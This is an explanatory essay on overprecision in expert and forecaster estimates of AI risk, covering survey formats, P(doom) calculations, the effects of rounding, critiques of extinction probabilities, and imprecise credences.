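# Overprecision in expert and forecaster estimates of AI risk

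## What is overprecision, and how do experts state their beliefs about AI risk?

Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence in which people are surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists have mostly studied it with general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile, but it may also affect forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Policymakers consult AI researchers, skilled forecasters and commentators, who estimate how soon machines will outperform human workers and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If these estimates are too precise, they can mislead even when their central values are reasonable, because too narrow a range leaves out outcomes that deserve preparation.

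In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) suspects that many people hold very confident opinions about where AI is going, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. This is an impression from conversation, and testing it requires people to state beliefs that events can contradict. Carlini complains that confident people tend to make claims nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason", instead of claims like "an AI system will never beat a human at Go", which a single match could disprove.

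### Credence, calibration and hit rate

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that a company will release a certain product this year thinks the company is nine times as likely not to release it as to release it. A person is well calibrated if their credences match how often the events happen. If they give a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them occur.

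People can estimate a quantity, such as the best score on a mathematics test, by stating a range and how sure they are that it contains the true value. If they are 90% sure, the range is called a 90% range. The hit rate is the share of stated ranges that turn out to contain the true value.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, and five of the ranges contain the truth. The 50% hit rate is well below the stated 90%, which suggests overprecision. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the outcomes were independent, five or fewer hits would occur about once in 600 such sets. Seven or fewer would occur about 7% of the time, so a forecaster with seven hits might simply have been unlucky.

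This calculation depends a good deal on whether the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI often are not. If AI as a whole advances faster than the forecaster expected, several ranges can miss for the same reason, and five such misses are much weaker evidence of overprecision than five independent ones.

Overprecision is a mismatch between how sure people say they are and how accurate they are, so detecting it requires knowing both. A narrow range is not necessarily a fault, since people who know a lot can justifiably give narrow ranges. A good hit rate also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Someone who gave nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that missed would have a hit rate of exactly 90%.

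### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz answers right but got only three. Overplacement is thinking too well of one's performance relative to other people's, as when a student expects the best score in the class but half the class does better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. In one of their examples, 100 students are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5 on a ten-item quiz, but 20 of them scored above 5.

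Moore and Healy measure each of these errors separately. They treat a belief about a score as a probability distribution over all possible scores. Overestimation is the mean of that distribution minus the actual score. Overplacement is the lead a person expects to have over someone else minus the actual lead. A student who expects 8 points, expects a classmate to get 6, and then ties with the classmate at 7 has overestimated by one point and overplaced by two. A person is overprecise when their distribution is narrower than it should be, given the actual scores.

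People can commit one of these errors while committing the opposite of another. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their estimates of others. They acknowledge that this theory is little help in predicting when overprecision will occur. They find overprecision the most persistent of the three errors, with people's 90% ranges in earlier studies containing the correct answer less than half the time.

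Overprecision is the only kind of overconfidence at issue in forecasts of AI. Researchers who survey people about AI chiefly want their beliefs about the world, such as when a machine will be able to do some task or whether humanity will survive the century. Respondents' opinions of their own skill are a separate matter and don't determine whether their ranges are too narrow.

The kinds of overconfidence are harder to separate when a question has only two possible answers. Moore and Healy discuss a 1977 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is too sure they picked the right option both overestimates their performance on that item and is overprecise about it, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the answer. People also can't coherently be too sure they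 picked the wrong option in this format, because being sure that "precious stone" is wrong means being sure that "liqueur" is right.

Likewise, a 2% credence in extinction is a 98% credence that it will not happen, so a person can be too sure at either end of the scale. Extremity is a credence's closeness to 0 or 1, so 2% and 98% are equally extreme.

### Ranges and single probabilities

People mainly state beliefs about AI either as a range for a quantity, such as a benchmark score or the year some ability arrives, or as a single probability that an event will happen, such as extinction by 2100.

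One observation shows whether a range contains the truth, and a few dozen observations give a usable hit rate. The same check works for ranges other than 90% ranges. Some surveys ask for a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values that the respondent thinks the truth has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. These bound a 50% range, so the right hit rate is one half. For arrival dates, a respondent can name the years by which a milestone has a 10% and a 90% chance of having arrived, which bound an 80% range. Such a range can take a long time to check, because the result isn't known until the milestone arrives or the last year in the range passes.

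A single probability, such as a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, has no interval that could contain or miss the truth. The outcome won't show whether the estimate was right, either. Survival would be compatible with 5%, but also with 0.1% or 30%. Extinction would be compatible with 5% too, since events with that probability sometimes happen, and no one would be left to score the forecast. A meteorologist can collect all the days given a 5% chance of rain and count how many were wet, but nobody can collect a comparable set of extinctions.

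Asking more people does not add more trials. Moore and Healy could pool their 100 students because each student had a separate score. A thousand researchers who each put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% are all predicting the same outcome, so their answers provide only one trial.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organizers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median, or middle, answer. The teams learn within days how well they did. The paper reports that, in earlier experiments, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate about events as people who predicted the events directly, at least over short periods. It also concedes that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth, since the teams may share a misconception.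 This is a serious gap for overprecision, because if a whole group is too sure, its members can predict one another perfectly without ever learning that they are too sure.

Karger and his coauthors point to past work suggesting that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven forecasts when they will not soon learn whether they were right. People may therefore be most prone to overprecision on the questions that are hardest to check, such as those about the distant future.

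A single probability has no hit rate, so people look for other signs of misplaced certainty in it, and they can easily confuse extremity, numerical specificity and resilience. Extremity is how close the probability is to 0% or 100%. Numerical specificity is how finely someone states the number, so 2.76% is more specific than "about 3%" but hardly more extreme. Resilience is how little the person expects their credence to change when new evidence arrives. If two people both say 3%, one after years of study and the other as a first guess, only the guesser may expect a single good argument to change the number.

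Finally, a person's credences are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, because extinction by 2050 would also count as extinction by 2100. An outsider can check coherence without waiting for the event, but coherent credences can still be badly wrong.

### Four surveys and their formats

How sure people appear also depends on the form in which they have to answer. Moore and Healy note that some ways of asking for a range produce less overprecision than others. Four surveys together cover the main forms.

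AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which followed similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the subject of *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute later began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Carlini's questionnaire is a one-person project on a personal website.

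| Survey | Date | Who answered | How many | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | Fall 2023 | Researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues | 2,778, or 15% of those contacted | Three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone; a single probability for extinction |
| XPT | June to October 2022 | Superforecasters and subject experts | 169: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | On AI risk, a probability for each of 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
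| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists; also superforecasters and members of the public | 339 experts | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for quantities; probabilities for events |
| Carlini's reader survey | From November 25, 2024 | Any reader who chose to | No total in the invitation | 90% ranges for about half of some 30 questions; probabilities for the rest |

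Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those in LEAP qualified by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to summarize the XPT's AI forecasts, cautions that there is little evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. By contrast, Grace and colleagues describe the AI researchers they surveyed as experts in AI with no known unusual skill at forecasting.

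ESPAI randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats for questions about when milestones would arrive. Half saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Respondents who saw fixed probabilities stated an 80% range directly, through their 10% and 90% answers. For those who saw fixed years, the range usually has to be read from the fitted curve, so its width depends partly on the choice of curve. To keep the survey short, each respondent got only four of the 39 tasks, which left about 250 estimates per task.

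The extinction questions in ESPAI and the XPT describe different events. Each ESPAI respondent saw one of three wordings. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and only one set a time limit, which was 100 years. XPT forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by a given date. A future in which billions of people survive but are permanently and severely disempowered would count in ESPAI but not in the XPT. The XPT had a separate question about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

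The XPT's 80 experts came from several fields, and far fewer answered as AI experts. Hadshar's table lists 30 AI experts for AI catastrophe and 29 for AI extinction, compared with 88 superforecasters for each. (Hadshar's text swaps the totals for superforecasters and experts, as the count of 88 superforecasters shows.) Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for good reasons. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

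LEAP participants answer questions with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and some of these questions resolve within months. Their pay depends partly on accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards people most for reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person whose real credence is *p* and who reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters who exaggerate their certainty therefore reduce their pay on average. Murphy and colleagues point out that ESPAI respondents had no such incentive.

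Carlini offered readers a yearly email through January 2030 showing how their predictions were holding up, but no money. His questionnaire comes closest to the format of the psychology experiments because participants state 90% ranges themselves. Its weakness is that anyone could take part, so the results can be better evidence about people who follow AI than about experts.

### Five suspected signs

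Five features of answers to questions like these have led people to suspect overprecision:

- The ranges look narrow, meaning that within-forecaster variance, the uncertainty each person states, seems small for a subject so full of surprises.
- Some people give very specific probabilities of catastrophe, to a tenth or a hundredth of a percentage point, where it is hard to see what evidence could support the last digit.
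- Answers shift with the wording or format of a question when the thing asked about stays the same, which is called a framing effect and suggests that the stated number was never firm.
- Confident people disagree widely, so that between-forecaster variance, the spread among different people's central estimates, is large and many of them must be far from the truth.
- People change their minds over time, sometimes by more than their earlier confidence would have led anyone to expect.

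## Can a single probability of catastrophe be too precise?

People who call an estimate of AI risk "too precise" may be objecting to its extremity, its numerical specificity or its resilience, which can vary independently. A probability of "50.00%" for heads on a fair coin is specific to a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is the least extreme probability possible. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of ten million can reasonably say that the chance of winning is "about one in ten million", which is very extreme but loosely stated. An extreme credence is overprecise only if the person's evidence doesn't justify being that close to certain.

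Resilience is harder to see because the number doesn't show it. A gambler might give heads a 50% chance both on an ordinary coin and on a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. After seeing one toss of each, the gambler would still give heads a 50% chance on the ordinary coin's next toss, but would know every future result of the trick coin.

Two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% can differ in the same way. Suppose Ann thinks the risk depends on whether current safety methods will work on much more capable systems. She gives this a 50% chance, and puts the risk at 1% if they work and 19% if they don't. Ben thinks the risk is 10% either way. They would accept the same bets today, but a study that settled whether the methods will work would change Ann's estimate to 1% or 19% and leave Ben's at 10%. Ann also has a reason, which Ben lacks, to delay an irreversible decision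 until the study is finished.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, distinguish probability, the chance that a statement is true, from confidence, how sound one's basis is for judging that chance. They point out that foreign policy analysts often seem to conflate the two. A 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election explained a set of phrases for stating probability, but its key judgments gave only levels of confidence, such as "high" and "moderate".

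### The last digits of 2.76%

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) reached that figure by multiplying guesses. He started from a list of 11 claims that would each undercut the case for doom. He gave the claim that artificial general intelligence isn't coming soon a 15% chance of being true, estimated the others, and combined the results into a 30.63% chance of doom.

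He then multiplied 0.3063 by each of three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters consider the risk small, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. The result is 0.0276.

The inputs were all one- or two-digit guesses, and Robins wrote that one of them came from nothing but "vibes". If he had discounted for the superforecasters by 0.3 instead of 0.2, the answer would have been 4.1%. He also mistakenly applied his Bayes factors to the probability. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of a claim, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Applied to the odds, the same factors give 3.8%.

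Robins soon revised the post and its title to 3.38%, which is 0.09 (the product of the three factors) times a new starting point of 37.5%. The correct calculation from that starting point gives 5.1%. Robins then raised his estimate from about 3% to about 8% in a debate with Liron Shapira, who had drawn up the list of claims, according to Shapira's notes to *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*.

Robins's estimate had risen to 17.42% by August 2026. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) attributes most of the rise to a change of model and only a modest part to new evidence. He now averages his own 42.22% with a superforecaster median of 0.88%, giving the superforecasters a weight of 60%, which he calls largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have produced 9.1%. He also mentions that he could have adjusted logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight would have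 produced 4.9%.

So the estimate was very specific and not at all resilient. That doesn't make Robins overprecise, because he never claimed it was firm. He had put the risk at 1% to 5% before doing the sums, said he wasn't confident in the result, and described "wide error bars" around the later figure. Readers can use the digits to retrace his arithmetic and find the mistake, though the digits do harm if readers take them as a sign of evidence that doesn't exist.

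Rounding 2.76% to 3% would have lost almost no accuracy. Under the Brier score, reporting *q* when one's real credence is *p* raises the expected penalty by (*q* − *p*)², which here is about 0.000006. If independent events each had a true probability of exactly 2.76%, a forecaster who said 2.76% would need about 50,000 of them to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who said 3%.

### What rounding does to real forecasts

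Coarser rounding can make forecasts noticeably less accurate. Friedman and colleagues measured this effect using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, and the questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

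The researchers scored the original forecasts, rounded them and scored them again. To round, they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with its bin's midpoint. With three bins, for example, every forecast from 67% up became 83.3%. Using two bins is roughly like calling something likely or unlikely, and using three is roughly like expressing "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence. Seven bins roughly match a list of phrases, such as "very unlikely", that intelligence analysts have used. Since forecasts on the same question are not independent, the researchers calculated one average score per question for each group and compared those averages.

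The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score after rounding, with the median in parentheses. Higher scores are worse.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

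The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were already so good. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the penalty to 0.0051, which is nearly 13 times as much but still small in absolute terms.

These results are evidence that people can make meaningful distinctions finer than "likely" and "unlikely" about complicated events, but they don't support hundredths of a percentage point. For each person, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. The test was cautious, and finer distinctions may also carry information, but the study doesn't establish that they do.

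The evidence that precision improves accuracy applies only partly to small probabilities. The lowest of the seven bins runs from 0% to 14%, and when the researchers rounded only the forecasts in that bin, the superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding these low forecasts improved the median score slightly, by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more harshly, it improved the median by 7.5%. Some of these forecasters had probably gone too close to zero, which would have been a mistake whether they wrote "about 1%" or "1.00%", and moving their forecasts to 7% reduced the penalty for their worst errors.

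The study doesn't cover unique events decades away. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about horizons of several years. Someone who wants to defend an estimate of 2% rather than 7% for human extinction from AI can cite the study as evidence that some people can tell such probabilities apart in geopolitics, but it doesn't show whether anyone can do so for extinction.

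### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Most people round unprompted. In the Good Judgment data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another 25% were other multiples of five. Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but it can matter a great deal near zero, where a forecaster who thinks in steps of five must turn a 1% risk into either 0% or 5%. People disagree about whether the risk of AI catastrophe is nearer 0.1%, 1% or 10%, so rounding may distort their stated beliefs more than unnecessary decimals do.

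Another problem is that people sometimes say 50% to mean "I don't know". Occasionally 50% is the right answer for someone who doesn't know. Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, but everyone should give a probability very near 50%, since nothing favors either answer.

"Extinction" and "no extinction" are not evenly matched in this way. Someone who knows nothing about whether AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war will be the main cause of human extinction this century might answer 50% for each. Those probabilities add up to 150%, which is incoherent because only one of the three can be the main cause. Survey designers can check for such answers by asking about several mutually exclusive outcomes, or by adding a "don't know" option and counting how many 50% answers disappear.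 The answers that disappear were probably never credences, and it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of either caution or alarm.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing policy on such probabilities at all, whether precise or rounded. They argue that a government that burdens people, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A probability doesn't provide one without an explanation of where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could explain it, and argue that each fails for human extinction caused by AI.

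One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

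A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have estimated the computing power a humanlike system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those for asteroids, and the comparison with the brain does not address loss of control.

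That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's record could show that it deserves trust. Success in predicting elections is little guide to predicting AI extinction, and ordinary scores barely change when a forecaster misjudges rare events. They imagine forecaster F, who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and forecaster G, who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

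Those totals depend heavily on the setup. Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different events to predict, so luck in how the events turn out outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either rule. If organizers also ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A tournament could therefore expose a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare dangers, but it couldn't show that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or coups carries over to AI extinction. This part of the argument therefore depends more on the lack of a reference class than on the scoring rules.

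Defenders of forecasting reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite the view that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class, and they describe ways to forecast unique geopolitical events more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness comes in degrees, but consider human extinction from AI far more unique than any geopolitical event. They are probably right, but that doesn't settle what a government should assume in the meantime.

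A government's decisions about precautions imply a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if it declines to name a number. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe that the government considers 1,000 times as bad as the precaution's cost. On average, the precaution is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, so officials who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should hold up whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

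Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. A jury can acquit a defendant it considers probably guilty, so an acquittal doesn't reveal how likely the jury thinks guilt is. This is a fair point about what a refusal implies. But societies choose their burdens of proof partly by how bad each kind of mistake would be, and weighing an unnecessary restriction against extinction requires at least a rough idea of how likely extinction is.

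Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. The forum post *Why I think P(AI doom) ≈ 20%* argues that a figure, unlike "maybe", invites others to ask why it isn't 80% or 1%. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% P(doom) as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit for it near 0.015%.

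Some critics accept numerical forecasts but want them to address different questions. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with quantities that are easier to observe, such as how often current alignment techniques fail. Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, another forum post, argues that people treat the figure like a constant of nature when it depends on what they do about the risk. Forecasters could address this objection by giving a separate probability for each policy.

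If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, estimates of extinction risk rest on very little evidence. People who give these estimates are overprecise only if they are more confident than the evidence justifies. Someone who says "about 5%, and it's mostly a guess" already accepts most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### Does a range around one probability mean anything?

Someone who wants to admit this uncertainty may say "5%, but anywhere from 1% to 20%". A range for a benchmark score is right if it contains the score, but this range can't be right or wrong in the same way, because no one will ever observe the "true" probability of extinction.

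Some philosophers think that such a range can describe a person's belief better than any single number. Elga, who disagrees, illustrates their view with a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems unjustified, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. James Joyce, one of the philosophers Elga quotes, holds that the proper response to such unspecific evidence is to give no precise probability. He represents a person's belief by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not exclude.

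The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a person learns from new evidence by updating every member of the set separately. If a set runs from 1% to 20%, and the evidence is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the lower end rises to 3.9% and the upper end to 50%. The odds at the top remain about 25 times those at the bottom. When evidence has the same strength for every member, updating shifts the set but leaves the ratio between its highest and lowest odds unchanged.

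In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) reaches a similar position from statistics. He criticizes policy analysts for regularly expressing certainty about the effects of policies when their conclusions depend on unsupported assumptions. Weaker assumptions are easier to believe, but they usually yield only upper and lower bounds. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2020) considers why researchers publish single figures anyway. One suggested explanation is that they are responding to incentives.

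A simple calculation shows how such bounds would work for AI. Suppose that a catastrophe requires people to build superhuman AI, the AI to have dangerous goals, and everyone to fail to stop it. If an analyst can defend only ranges of 50% to 90% for the first condition, 10% to 60% for the second given the first, and 5% to 50% for the third given the first two, the overall probability lies between 0.25% and 27%. This range contains every value compatible with the assumptions the analyst is willing to defend, and critics can challenge it by challenging those assumptions. Choosing a single figure within it would require further assumptions, which Manski's work suggests the analyst should at least disclose.

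Elga objects that a range gives bad guidance about what to do. Suppose a person's credence that it will rain is the range from 10% to 80%, and someone offers two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. For someone with a single credence *p*, Bet A is worth taking when *p* is below 60% and Bet B when *p* is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the person's range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so each bet looks optional, and the person may turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational.

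The person could avoid this problem by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains.

Elga later conceded that his argument fails against one rule. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) considers people who choose the option whose lowest expected payoff across the whole range is highest, and who know in advance that they will keep doing so. With the range from 10% to 80%, such a person would refuse either bet on its own. If they know both are coming, though, they see that accepting A will lead them to accept B and gain a certain $5, while refusing A will lead them to refuse B and gain nothing, so they accept both. The rule has an odd drawback, since it sometimes requires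 people to pay to avoid relevant information. Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) defends ranges differently, arguing that choices spread over time actually support them once one appreciates how complicated people's intuitions about rational decisions are.

If Elga is right, his conclusion still applies only to perfectly rational agents, and it allows two of them to have different exact credences on the same evidence. On his view, a person who gives one number for extinction is not overprecise merely for leaving out a range. If Joyce is right, the single number misdescribes a belief based on unspecific evidence, but scoring can't easily show this. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Tournament organizers therefore can't pay people for ranges in a way that always makes honest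 reporting the single best strategy.

The single number a forecaster reports also depends on how they summarize their uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief. But the mean is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for a precaution, because it includes the one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%. Two forecasters with identical uncertainty could therefore publish 0.1% and 3.4%.

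The range can also be read as a forecast of where the forecaster's own credence will be later, which makes it testable. When Ann says "10%, with a range of 1% to 19%", she means that the coming study will take her to one end or the other. Other forecasters could state a 90% range for the credence they will hold in a year, and after enough years and questions, researchers could calculate how often the ranges were right. The rules of probability also limit these ranges, because the average of the credences a person expects to hold later must equal the credence they hold now. Someone at 2% might expect a 95% chance of falling to 1% and a 5% chance of rising to 21%, so an honest range around a small probability can extend much further above it than below it.

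Robins's history shows how wide such ranges may need to be. His original 1% to 5% would have failed within 14 months as a prediction of his future views, though he didn't offer it as one. He changed his estimate mainly because he decided his method had been wrong, so forecasters who state such a range need to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning as well as for news.

How much someone expects their estimate to change still does not measure how good their evidence is. A person who says 50% about whether the number of births in 1984 was even has essentially no evidence, but can expect to keep saying 50% for life because no one will count the births. Forecasters of extinction may be in a similar position if they expect to learn little before it is too late. Their credences could then stay steady for decades without ever having much support.

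## Are the ranges that forecasters give for AI too narrow?

In fields other than AI, people's ranges have usually been too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contained the true value as little as 50% of the time. But people might do better in their own field than on the quiz questions that psychologists usually ask.

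Economists offer a closer comparison with AI experts. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs every quarter, they assign probabilities to several ranges for a quantity such as next year's growth. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Optimism doesn't explain the gap, since Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias, according to an abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

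Dozens of economists predict the same growth figure, so the 16,559 tests are not independent. But the survey covers more than half a century of booms and recessions, so one or two shocks can't account for the whole gap.

The economists' overconfidence also depends on how far ahead they look. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared their stated uncertainty with the size of their errors from 1982 to 2022. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes them as fairly accurate in the near term but overconfident a year or two out. A post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, adds that at horizons of up to a year, their stated uncertainty roughly matches their errors and rises and falls with them, but at longer horizons it does neither.

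Most questions about AI concern events more than a year away, and AI forecasters have had much less practice and feedback than these economists. It would therefore be surprising if the AI forecasters' ranges were wide enough, but someone would have to examine the ranges to confirm that they are too narrow.

### Why people give narrow ranges

One explanation for overly narrow ranges, suggested by Peter Juslin and colleagues, is that people recall a handful of similar cases and treat their spread as the spread of all possible cases. Suppose a forecaster remembers how much five benchmark scores rose in a year, and gives the smallest and largest rises as a range for the next one. If all six rises come from the same distribution, the new one is as likely as any other to be the smallest or the largest of the six. It therefore has a 2 in 6 chance of falling outside the range, and a 67% chance of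 falling inside. With *n* remembered cases, the chance of falling inside is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so the forecaster would need 19 cases to reach 90%. Few people can recall 19 comparable cases in AI, and older cases may be a poor guide if progress has sped up.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people anchor on a best guess, move outward until the values begin to seem implausible, and stop too soon. If anchoring were the only cause of narrow ranges, asking for a best guess should make them even narrower by drawing attention to the anchor. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman instead found that people who also gave a middle estimate were less overprecise than people who gave only the two ends. Anchoring may still contribute, but it can't be the main cause in every question format.

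People may also prefer informative answers to safe ones. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The correct number at the time was 159, so only the wide estimate was right, but most people preferred the narrow one. This preference is sensible in ordinary conversation, because "50 to 300" is almost useless. An AI expert who is used to giving informative answers to journalists or officials might do the same in a survey.

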